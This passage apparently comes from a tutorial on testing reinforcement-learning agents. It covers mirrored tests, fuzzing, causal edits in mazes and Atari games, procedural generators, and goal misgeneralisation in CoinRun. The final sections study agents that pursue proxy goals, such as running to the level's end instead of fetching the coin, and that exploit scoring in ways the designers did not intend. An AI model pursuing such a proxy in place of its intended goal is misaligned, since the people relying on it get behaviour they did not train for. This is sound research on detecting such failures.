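The board is symmetric, so columns 0 and 6 are equivalent, as are 1 and 5, and 2 and 4. The results match for the first two pairs, but the second player loses after an opening in column 2 and wins after its mirror image in column 4. At least one agent must therefore treat mirror images differently, and it could be the first player. If the first player defends better on the left than on the right, the second player faces a harder opponent after one opening than after the other. To test the second player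 alone, the tester has to mirror the opponent's later moves as well as the opening.

The experiment demonstrated *Gimitest*, a free toolkit that Gross and colleagues released for such tests. Most simulators have one function that starts a new run and another that carries out an action. *Gimitest* lets a tester insert code before and after each function to set up a state, change an observation or check what happened. The tester can then try the same edit on different agents without rewriting the simulator. In another demonstration, Gross and colleagues gave a pole-balancing agent a relaxation test, which started the pole closer to upright, and found over 100 bugs. *Gimitest* cannot yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not tried it with large external simulators such as CARLA, which simulates driving.

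### Testing a policy's own rules in mirrored situations

A tester can avoid many of these false alarms by checking whether symmetric behaviour would improve the agent's results. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do this in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. They record 600 runs of a trained policy and search them for simple rules that describe its behaviour, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". They keep a rule if it is at least 90% accurate and applies in at least 1% of situations.

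Next, they extend the rule by symmetry. In Pac-Man, where the agent collects pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, the rule about north becomes four rules, one for each direction. They run the policy again but force it to follow the extended rules. If its average return rises significantly, the policy has a weakness, because it behaves sensibly in one situation but not in the equivalent ones. If the symmetry is false, forcing the agent to respect it will usually lower the return or leave it unchanged, so the tester won't report a fault.

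In two Pac-Man levels, the policies had learned not to walk north into a wall when there was no food in that direction. Extending this rule to the other directions raised their returns. In one level, the original policy had learned only narrower versions of the rule for some other directions, with extra conditions unrelated to walls.

Tappler and colleagues tried the method in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five trained policies in each. In Pac-Man, 8–16% of the extended rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with 0–4% of randomly generated rule sets. In driving, the figures were 5–16% and 0–24%, and random rules did better in three of the five tasks. Tappler and colleagues suggest that random rules may have happened to correct other faults in the policies, or that the symmetries may not fit those tasks well. Left and right, for example, are not always interchangeable on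 a road. The significance test also allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, so the lowest driving figure could be due to chance.

Combining the useful rules improved average returns in all eleven environments, although only slightly at the road junction. In the smallest Pac-Man level with capsules that let the agent eat ghosts, the return rose from 1,024 to 1,269. Training the original policy for twice as long gave a return of only 1,018, so the extra training had not taught it to apply what it had learned in one direction to the other three.

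### Where to look for failures

All these tests need starting states, and a pair is of little use if any reasonable agent would pass it. *Fuzz testing* generates large numbers of varied inputs to find ones that cause failures. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five such methods with purely random starts. The tasks were driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), walking on two legs and driving in CARLA. They gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated every experiment five times.

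They had to exclude starts from which no agent could succeed, so they ran a second, independently trained policy from the same start and counted a crash only if that policy succeeded. This resembles comparing a policy with its earlier versions and has a similar limit, because it discards a start if both policies fail, even if a better policy would have succeeded.

| Method | Crashes, MountainCar | Crashes, walker | Crashes, CARLA | Tests run, walker | Kinds of crash, CARLA |
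|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 444,764 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 359,301 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 131,919 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 100,906 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 87,379 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 7,413 | 8.4 |

Random starts came second in both simpler tasks, ahead of four purpose-built methods, mainly because random testing was faster. On the walker, SeqDivFuzz caused a crash in 1.3% of its tests and random starts in 1.8%, but random testing ran 60 times as many tests because it spent no time choosing them. In CARLA, each test is slow and the number of possible starts is enormous, so guiding the choice of starts mattered more. The CARLA results also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of more than half the average for MDPFuzz.

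The crash counts overstate how much a tester learns, because Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if the start or the path differed at all. When they grouped the CARLA crashes by how the car moved, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes fell into only two groups, while G-Model's 188 fell into about ten. MDPFuzz favours starts where small changes have large effects, so it may keep finding variants of the same failure. The methods also rarely found crashes from the same starts, which is a reason to combine several.

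Fluri and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they searched for inconsistent chess ratings. They compared random boards with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the boards that had produced the largest differences. Differences exceeded 0.05 in 15.0% of cases with random boards and about 9% with the genetic algorithm, but the genetic algorithm found up to nine times as many differences above 0.75.

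## Editing the environment to find what an agent relies on

If an agent often fails in mazes with a grass floor, the grass may be causing the failures, or those mazes may differ from the others in some way the tester hasn't noticed. The tester can distinguish between these explanations by changing only the floor.

### Observing a feature and setting it

In an experiment by Déletang and colleagues, two agents looked for a reward at the end of the left or right arm of a T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the reward was always on the left with one floor and on the right with the other. Agent B had trained on all four combinations of floor and reward side. In mazes that followed A's training pattern, both agents went to the rewarded side about 99% of the time.

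As with the wall-reader in the corridor, those runs can't show which of the two cues A follows. Déletang and colleagues therefore decided at random whether to move the reward to the other arm, without changing the floor:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the reward happens to be on the left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes right when the reward happens to be on the right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
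| Goes left when the tester puts the reward on the left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Goes right when the tester puts the reward on the right | 47.3% | 99.6% |

B still found the reward, but A reached it only about half the time. When Déletang and colleagues instead set the floor at random, A went to the side that floor had indicated in training in 99.6% of runs on one floor and 98.7% on the other.

Let $T$ be the arm that the agent chooses, $R$ the arm with the reward and $F$ the floor. The first row of the table gives $P(T=l \mid R=l)$, the probability that the agent goes left in mazes where the reward happens to be on the left. The third row gives $P(T=l \mid do(R=l))$. The *do-operator* replaces whatever normally determines the reward's location with a fixed value and leaves everything else as it was. If $p_f$ is the probability that the agent goes left on floor $f$ when the reward is on the left,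 the two probabilities are

$$P(T=l \mid R=l) = \sum_f p_f\,P(F=f \mid R=l),$$
$$P(T=l \mid do(R=l)) = \sum_f p_f\,P(F=f).$$

The second equation is the *adjustment formula*. It differs from the first only in how it weights the floors. Suppose that A ignores the reward and goes left in 99.6% of runs on the floor that used to mean "left" and in 1.3% of runs on the other floor. In mazes that follow the pattern, a reward on the left always comes with the "left" floor, so the result is $1 \times 0.996 + 0 \times 0.013 = 0.996$. If the tester chooses the reward's side and the two floors are equally common, the result is $0.5 \times 0.996 + 0.5 \times 0.013 = 0.505$. The measured rates of 53.6% and 47.3% are close to this. They also add up to about 100%, as they should for an agent that ignores the reward, even if one floor came up slightly more often.

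If a few of the original mazes had broken the pattern, a tester could have estimated the 0.013 from those mazes without moving anything. None did, so measuring it required an experiment. Adjusting for other features of the maze also works only if the tester has thought of them and recorded them. Choosing the reward's location at random breaks its connection with every other feature, including ones nobody has noticed.

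Moving the reward showed that A wasn't following it, but didn't show what A was following instead. The maze was simple enough that the floor was easy to identify as the feature A followed, but Déletang and colleagues warn that finding the misleading feature can be much harder elsewhere.

In another example from Déletang and colleagues, a red and a blue agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One chooses its direction at random and the other usually copies it. However long a tester watches, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 50%, because the steps match equally often whichever agent leads. The researchers then forced red to step left. If blue went right, the probability that it was the leader rose to 82%. If blue also went left, the probability fell only to 36%, since a blue leader would have gone left half the time.

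### Where an agent keeps its memory

Editing can also show where an agent stores information. In a second T-maze, a tile of grass or sand at the start indicates which arm holds the reward. The agent sees only one cell in each direction, so it can't see the tile when it has to turn. An agent whose network had a memory solved this maze in 99.6% of runs. An agent without memory did nearly as well, succeeding in 99.0% of runs with one tile and 97.7% with the other.

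An agent without memory can still use its position to track which tile it encountered. If it walks along the left wall after one tile and along the right wall after the other, it can simply turn towards the nearer wall at the end. To test for this, Déletang and colleagues pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The agent with memory still reached the reward in 99.6% of runs. The agent without memory reached it in 10.7% of runs after a push to the right and 0.4% after a push to the left.

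If the push had only made the agent pick an arm at random, it would have succeeded half the time. Success rates this far below half mean that the agent usually turned towards the wall it had been pushed to, so it was using the wall to choose. This matters in practice only if something could push the agent off course in normal use.

### Two agents, a key and a door

Déletang and colleagues also built a room much like the corridor with the key and the door. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed ones. Both reached the reward behind the door in about 98–99% of runs. When the door was closed, each picked up the key in 99.8% of runs. When it was open, A picked up the key in 51.3% of runs and B in 99.6%. B therefore fetches the key whether or not the door is open. A responds to the door but still collects many unneeded keys, some of which may have been on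 its way.

The testers also controlled whether the agent got the key. Without it, A reached the reward in 49.7% of runs, about what one would expect if half the doors were open. B, which had never gone through a door without a key in training, reached the reward in only 33.4% of runs, so it probably failed at some open doors as well.

To measure how much the door affects the reward by way of the key, Déletang and colleagues multiplied the two effects together. For a door in state $d$, with $K$ for whether the agent has the key and $R=1$ for reaching the reward, they calculated

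$$f(d) = \sum_k P(R=1 \mid do(K=k))\,P(K=k \mid do(D=d)).$$

For agent A, the formula gives 0.978 with the door closed and $0.979 \times 0.513 + 0.497 \times 0.487 = 0.744$ with it open, a difference of 0.23. For B, the difference is 0.001. A actually reached the reward in 99.5% of rooms with an open door. The formula gives a lower figure because it averages the key's effect over open and closed doors, although the key has little effect when the door is open. The difference is useful for detecting that A's decision to fetch the key depends on the door, but not for predicting how often A will succeed.

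All these experiments need a simulator that the tester can edit. A tester who has only a recording must rely on what similar agents do. In a last example, an unknown agent enters the right-hand room of an identical pair and takes a red reward instead of a green one. Déletang and colleagues calculated a 99.2% probability that it would also have taken the red reward in the left-hand room. But the calculation assumes that the agent was trained to collect either red or green rewards, and the recording cannot confirm this.

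### Editable video games

Researchers have long tested reinforcement-learning agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. The games' source code isn't public, and testers could change little about them, so many claims about what agents had learned went unchecked. *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rewrites three of the games so that a tester can pause play, edit any part of the state and continue. The copies aren't exact, but agents trained on them reached similar scores and rankings in most cases.

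One of the claims concerned Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Researchers had reported that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks quickly. Tosch and colleagues removed all but one of the bricks in a column, timed how long an agent took to hit the remaining brick, and repeated this for every brick. An agent aiming for tunnels should have taken similar times for columns in mirror-image positions. Instead, the agent cleared one central column very quickly, the column to its left a little more slowly, and most of the rest in about equal times, because it kept hitting the ball to the same places however the bricks were arranged.

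In Amidar, the player moves through a maze while avoiding enemies. The enemies in the original game seem to follow a fixed list of positions. If a tester moves one, it jumps straight back to the next position on its list, so the edit has no lasting effect. Tosch and colleagues therefore had to replace the list with other rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player on sight. At first, an agent did surprisingly well even when the enemies started close to it, because it could jump over them. When the researchers removed the jump, the agent died quickly under every rule except the fixed list. This suggests that it had memorised the enemies' routes rather than learning to avoid enemies in general.

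In Space Invaders, the player can hide from enemy fire behind three shields. Removing two shields, or all of them, did not change where the agent spent its time, so there was no sign that it used them for cover.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes similar tests with another editable version of Amidar. It distinguishes states that the agent could reach but normally doesn't, such as those in which a human player hands over control, from states that it can never reach in the original game. For the unreachable states, the experimenters also trained new agents on each edited version of the game to find out what score was possible, since a low score might otherwise mean only that the edit had made the game harder.

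Editable games can also test explanations based on *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used these maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They tested three kinds of map on Atari games and concluded that such maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

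### Worse scores in simpler games

Saliency maps can mislead, as in the game Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. A trained agent's saliency map highlights the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible even though the agent could be using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. This is possible because the computer opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when it is below, which usually keeps the paddle at about the same height as the ball.

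Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this by making the opponent stand still while the ball moves towards the agent. This change should not make the game harder. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, won by an average of 19 points before the change and lost by 15 after it.

They made such edits by overwriting values in the game's memory as it ran, which avoids the need for source code. *HackAtari* (2024) presented the first version of their tool, with 50 variations of 16 games, and it now has more than 224 variations of 33 games. Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms on 17 games and 32 variations. All the agents had trained only on the original games. The table shows typical scores before and after an edit for three of the algorithms and for people who were not expert players:

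| Edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway (crossing a busy road): all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
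| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Raw scores can mislead when an edit changes how many points are available. In Asterix, one edit replaces the player's character with Obelix, and even an agent that acts at random then scores 2,062 instead of 219. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the random agent's score, $R$, from the tested agent's score, $M$, both before and after the edit:

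$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{edited}} - R_{\text{edited}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

A result of −100% means the agent does no better than chance after the edit. DQN's score in Asterix fell from 10,212 to 3,812, a drop of 63% in raw points but 82% by this measure.

People played one variation of each of 15 games. On those variations, PPO's score fell by more than half in 13 games, with a median fall of about 98%. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network, lost more than half its score in 10 games. It was the only algorithm whose score hardly changed in the edited Pong and that did well with the stopped cars in Freeway, so the other algorithms' failures in these two games were not inevitable.

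In some games, the fall in score has a simpler explanation. The player in Kangaroo has to rescue a baby kangaroo, but can also earn points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents prefer fighting to rescuing. If the tester removes the monkeys, an agent that earned its points by punching them loses that source of points, so the edit shows what the agent relied on. But the agent was following the reward correctly, since the game does give points for punching. Part of the problem is that the score doesn't match what the designers wanted. Removing the enemies in the submarine game Seaquest has a similar effect.

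### The comparison with people

Human scores show whether an edit made the game harder. Blüml and colleagues analysed results from 128 people. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the edited version for 15. Scores were higher on the edited version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the edit added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

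People always played the edited version second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. In Ms. Pac-Man, the order may instead have lowered their scores, which had already begun to fall between practice and the first test, possibly because players were tired. To separate these effects, half the players could start with the edited game. People also kept learning as they played, but the agents did not. One example of the study's instructions describes the edit in advance ("All cars are stopped."), a hint the agents didn't get.

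The human players also started with lower scores than the agents, so their scores had less room to fall. In Pong, they lost by about 15 points before the edit and 12 after it, so DQN's loss by 15 in the edited game is close to the human result. In Breakout, people's scores rose from 8 to 10, while IMPALA still scored 76 after losing three quarters of its points. The comparison is therefore good evidence that most of the edits don't make the games harder, but it doesn't show much about whether an expert human's score would hold up.

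Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a processed description of the objects on the screen. An agent that sees only the objects' outlines scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change, as expected, because outlines contain no colour. When the edit changed how the game works, the same agent's score fell from 19 to 12 in Pong and from 33 to 0 in Freeway with the stopped cars.

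### Images drawn by a generative model

A tester who edits a simulator changes a feature and sees whether the agent's action changes too. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) instead start by choosing a different action, then have a neural network draw a similar image in which the agent should take it. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots in the original image, but moves right in the generated one, where an enemy is missing.

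Their system first learns to compress the game image into 16 numbers from which another network can't work out what the agent will do. A generator then learns to redraw the image from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Because the numbers leave out whatever is connected with the choice of action, the generator has to infer it from the probabilities. Changing the probabilities then changes the parts of the image connected with that choice and should leave the rest unchanged.

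To find suitable probabilities, Olson and colleagues search near the agent's current internal state. If $A(s)$ is the agent's internal representation of image $s$, $E_w$ compresses it, $D_w$ reverses the compression, and $\pi$ gives the probability of the desired action $a'$, they look for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \left\{ \lVert z - E_w(A(s)) \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(D_w(z), a')\big) \right\}.$$

The first term keeps the new internal state close to the original, and the second favours states in which the agent is likely to choose $a'$.

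Olson and colleagues trained a flawed agent that couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well as a normal one. People without machine learning expertise were better at identifying the flawed agent when they were shown generated images than when they were shown real game images or given no explanation.

A generated image, however, gives weaker evidence than a simulator edit about what an agent relies on. It may show a situation that the game can't produce, and the tester can't continue playing from it because it has no underlying game state. The agent also chooses its action from four successive frames, but the image shows only one moment, so the tester can't tell how the objects are supposed to be moving.

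The image may also fail to change the agent's action. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out that the training of Olson and colleagues' generator does not directly require this change, and they found that its images often lacked the intended effect. They sort recorded game images by the action the agent took, then train a network to turn images from one group into images from another, with a direct penalty if the result seems to belong to the wrong group. Their method needs only the agent's choices, not its internal state, and in a user study it helped participants most in working out the strategies of different Pac-Man agents.

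Both methods learn from recordings of the agent's play, so they can reproduce coincidences in those recordings. In the T-maze, agent A always went left on one floor and right on the other, and the reward was always on the matching side. A generator trained on those runs would probably change both the floor and the reward to turn "left" into "right", and the tester still wouldn't know which one the agent relied on.

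Olson and colleagues also tried picking the most similar real image in which the agent took the desired action. A real image always shows a possible state, but even among 25 million images, the closest was sometimes quite different from the original. Editing the simulator can produce a state that is both possible and close to the original, and generated images can help testers choose what to edit. In an example from Huber and colleagues, Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill, but goes straight to it in a generated image without a nearby ghost. This suggests that the agent is avoiding the ghost, which a tester can check by removing the ghost from the game and letting the agent play on.

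### When the edited game is merely unfamiliar

An agent may do badly in an edited game simply because it has never seen the edit before. If so, a fall in score doesn't show that the agent had been using a *shortcut*, such as following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Comparisons with people show that an edit doesn't make the game harder, but they don't rule out this explanation, because people know from life outside the game that a red ball is still a ball.

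Unfamiliarity alone can cause failure. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a square room. It succeeded in 98.6% of runs there, but in 71.1% when they moved the reward to the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. The agent had no practice with the other locations, and there was no misleading cue because the reward was the only thing to look for.

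But new situations don't always cause failure. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 different angles, many of which the agent may never have seen in training. The agent coped with most of them, although its scores varied widely. The tester therefore has to measure the effect of unfamiliarity in each case.

#### An equally unfamiliar edit that shouldn't matter

The tester can make a second edit that looks just as strange but leaves the suspected cue alone. If the agent fails only after the first edit, strangeness alone is not the explanation. Blüml and colleagues' results for Breakout include such a comparison, because they recoloured the bricks in one variation and the paddle and ball in another:

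| | Original | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 |

Recolouring the whole wall of bricks did not harm DQN or PPO, so their collapse after the other edit depends on how the paddle and ball look, not on a general sensitivity to new colours. The same change cut i-DQN's score by more than half, so general sensitivity to colour probably explains part of its failure.

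Even for PPO, this differs from the shortcut suspected in Pong, since the agent may be following the right object but recognising it too narrowly. The control is also imperfect because the two edits may not have been equally unusual for the network. The bricks cover more of the screen, but the number of changed pixels is only a rough measure of how unusual an image is.

Freeway has a similar pair of variations that stop all the cars, one with the cars at the edge and one with them elsewhere. PPO scored 31 in the original game, 39 with the cars at the edge and 8 with them elsewhere. Stopped traffic is equally new in both variations, so PPO's low score with the cars elsewhere must be related to their position. PPO may have learned to wait for nearby cars to pass, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

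Smaller edits can also help show what an agent relies on. When the shields in Space Invaders moved by one pixel, a change few players would notice, DQN's average score fell from 4,173 to 1,314. When they moved by three pixels, it fell to 475. PPO's score hardly changed in either case. The game looks almost the same after these edits, so DQN's lower scores show that its play depends on exact positions, which is a fault even if no shortcut is involved.

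#### Crossing the two features

A more informative control is to set the suspected cue and the proper one independently and test every combination, as in any factorial design. In the T-maze, the cues are the floor and the reward. The possible explanations then predict different success rates:

| What the agent does | Floor and reward agree | Floor and reward disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
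| Follows the reward | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follows the floor | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses when the combination is new | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Agent A reached the reward in about half of all runs, which fits an agent that follows the floor rather than one that guesses. The new combinations are still unfamiliar, but crossing works because an agent that relies on a shortcut makes a particular mistake, while a confused agent should make various ones. The agent that was pushed across the corridor made a particular mistake when it turned towards the wrong wall, as did an agent in the game CoinRun when it ran past a coin that researchers had moved.

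In Pong, an agent could lose by 15 points either because it follows the opponent's paddle or because a motionless opponent is unfamiliar, so the fall in score doesn't show which explanation is right. A crossed test would restore a state in which the ball is approaching, then set the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle independently. If the agent moves to the height of the opponent's paddle even when the ball is elsewhere, it is using the paddle, whereas if it moves to the ball, it is not. If it follows neither consistently, and this happens only when the two heights differ, unfamiliarity is the more likely explanation.

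## Generated families of environments

Editing a finished game by hand is slow and yields a few dozen variations at most. A *generator* is a program that builds environments from a random seed and *parameters*, such as the length of a corridor, and it can supply millions of variants. Changing the seed and changing a parameter are different tests, but testers often confuse them.

### Seeds and parameters

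A *contextual decision process* describes the whole family of variants at once. It consists of

$$(\Theta, S, A, I, T, R),$$

where all variants share the states $S$, the actions $A$ and the reward function $R$. The context $\theta \in \Theta$ determines the rest: $I(\theta)$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and $T(\theta, s, a)$ gives those of the next state. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call this an underspecified Markov decision process and each $\theta$ a *level*. In a version by Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, the agent receives only observations and may not know which level it is in.

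A generator is then a function $\theta = G(\psi, \omega)$ of parameters $\psi$ and a seed $\omega$. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, the usual benchmark score is an average over seeds,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[V(\pi; G(\psi,\omega))\right],$$

while a minimal pair keeps the seed and changes one parameter, from $\psi$ to $\psi'$:

$$V(\pi; G(\psi',\omega)) - V(\pi; G(\psi,\omega)).$$

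In a corridor generator, a new seed may change the corridor's length, the key's position and the colour of the walls at once. If an agent does worse with seed 8 than with seed 7, the tester can't tell which change was responsible. Testing thousands of seeds gives a good estimate of the agent's general performance but doesn't show what it relies on. To test that, the tester can keep seed 7 and compare the agent's behaviour with the door locked and unlocked. Repeating the comparison with many other seeds shows whether the agent's response to the unlocked door depends on the layout.

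Some parameters change too many features at once to give a minimal pair. CoinRun, a game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, has a difficulty setting from 1 to 3. The setting affects the number of sections in a level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear, so raising it from 1 to 2 amounts to many edits.

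Randomly generated features can also be correlated. In Leaper, the player crosses lanes of traffic and then a river, and levels with more road lanes tend to have more river lanes too. If an agent fails more often in levels with a wide river, the extra traffic may be the cause. Leaper is one of 16 generated games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) describe in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*.

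### Building a generator that can make minimal pairs

As with random events during a run, keeping the seed is not enough if the generator takes its random numbers from a single sequence. Suppose it draws a colour for the lock only when the door is locked:

| Number in the sequence | Door locked | Door unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| first | corridor length | corridor length |
| second | key position | key position |
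| third | lock colour | wall colour |
| fourth | wall colour | unused |

If a generator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, unlocking a door may also change the wall colour, and an agent that responds only to the walls may seem to respond to the lock. The generator should therefore use separate random streams for layout, appearance and dynamics, each with its own seed, and should tie each number within a stream to a named choice, such as "wall colour".

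Separate streams also let a tester redraw one group of features at a time. For example, a tester can run thousands of invariance tests on the same layout by changing only the appearance seed. Procgen wasn't built for this. In Chaser, a maze game, a new level seed changes the maze and also influences how the enemies choose to move through it.

MiniHack, which Samvelyan (2024) presents in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, lets researchers describe levels of a dungeon game in a short script. One script draws two rivers along random lines, places two monsters and turns 5% of the floor into trees. A variable sets whether the rivers are water, ice or lava. A tester can set this variable to change water to lava without moving the rivers, as long as the other random choices stay the same.

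The generator also has to check that each level is solvable. In a maze, it can do this by searching for a path. Abdel Sadek and colleagues solve their mazes exactly, which also gives the best possible return. In more complicated games, designers often rely on construction rules. Procgen's Climber, for instance, leaves out any enemy that would make a level impossible. Cobbe and colleagues believe that over 99% of Procgen levels are solvable, but don't guarantee it.

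Such safeguards can spoil a pair. If a tester moves a platform and the generator then removes an enemy to keep the level solvable, the pair differs in two ways. If the generator instead discards an impossible level and draws another, the two levels may have nothing in common. It is safer to check both levels without repairing either, drop the pair if one fails, and list the differences between the two finished levels before running the agent. The tester should also report how many pairs were dropped, because the remaining ones may be easier than average.

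### The gap between training levels and new ones

Researchers first used generators mainly to find out whether agents had memorised their training levels. In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels solved:

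| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent that solves 99% of its training levels may fail on a third of new ones. Both sets come from the same generator, so the new levels are no harder on average, and the gap measures how much the agent depends on having seen a level before. The number of training levels needed to close the gap varies with the task. In a maze game where the agent saw only the nearby cells, a gap of 12 points remained after training on 16,000 mazes.

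In Procgen, some agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to generalize to new ones. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where solving one led to the next. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

A new seed doesn't always produce a new level. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) tested agents in a small grid world. It had so few possible layouts that the researchers added random noise to the observations so that the agents wouldn't have seen them before. The noise makes the observations new, but the maze may still be one from training. Testers should compare the levels themselves and remove duplicates.

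### A coin that never moved

Good performance on new levels doesn't show that an agent has learned the intended task. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the ordinary game and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

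Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained for. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. A success rate counts both simply as failures, so a tester should record where the agent went as well as whether it got the coin.

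The training levels had different platforms, obstacles and backgrounds, but the coin was always in the same place relative to the end. Running to the end and fetching the coin therefore earned the same reward in every level, and adding more levels of the same kind could not distinguish the two behaviours. The wall-reader in the corridor example benefits in the same way as long as grey walls always come with locked doors.

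Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this argument precise. Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde R$ a *proxy goal*, such as reaching the end. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount $C$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ and training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, the result may be an agent that pursues only the proxy. The theorem shows that this can happen, but it doesn't predict which goal an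 agent will learn.

The share of distinguishing levels that an agent needs differs between games. Langosco and colleagues reported that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. In the three maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training needed about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third.

The range of positions also affects what the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of a level during training, the agent learned to fetch it from any position. But Langosco and colleagues found that in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, agents kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

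#### Coins collected in passing

Moving the coin does not always make a level distinguishing, because the agent may run into the coin on the way to the end. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, reports that an agent trained in the ordinary way on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may be only because the trained agent was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

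A tester can get a clearer result by keeping only levels where the coin lies off the agent's usual route. The tester can fix the seed, record the agent's route with the coin at the end of the level, then move the coin to a place the agent could easily have reached but didn't.

#### Which proxy the agent follows

An agent that runs past the coin might be heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so it was not aiming for the wall.

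The part of the network that predicts future reward during training behaved differently. Its predictions were highest when the agent was at the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. One agent can therefore contain two different mistakes about the same goal, and a tester who looks only at the reward predictions may misjudge what the agent will do.

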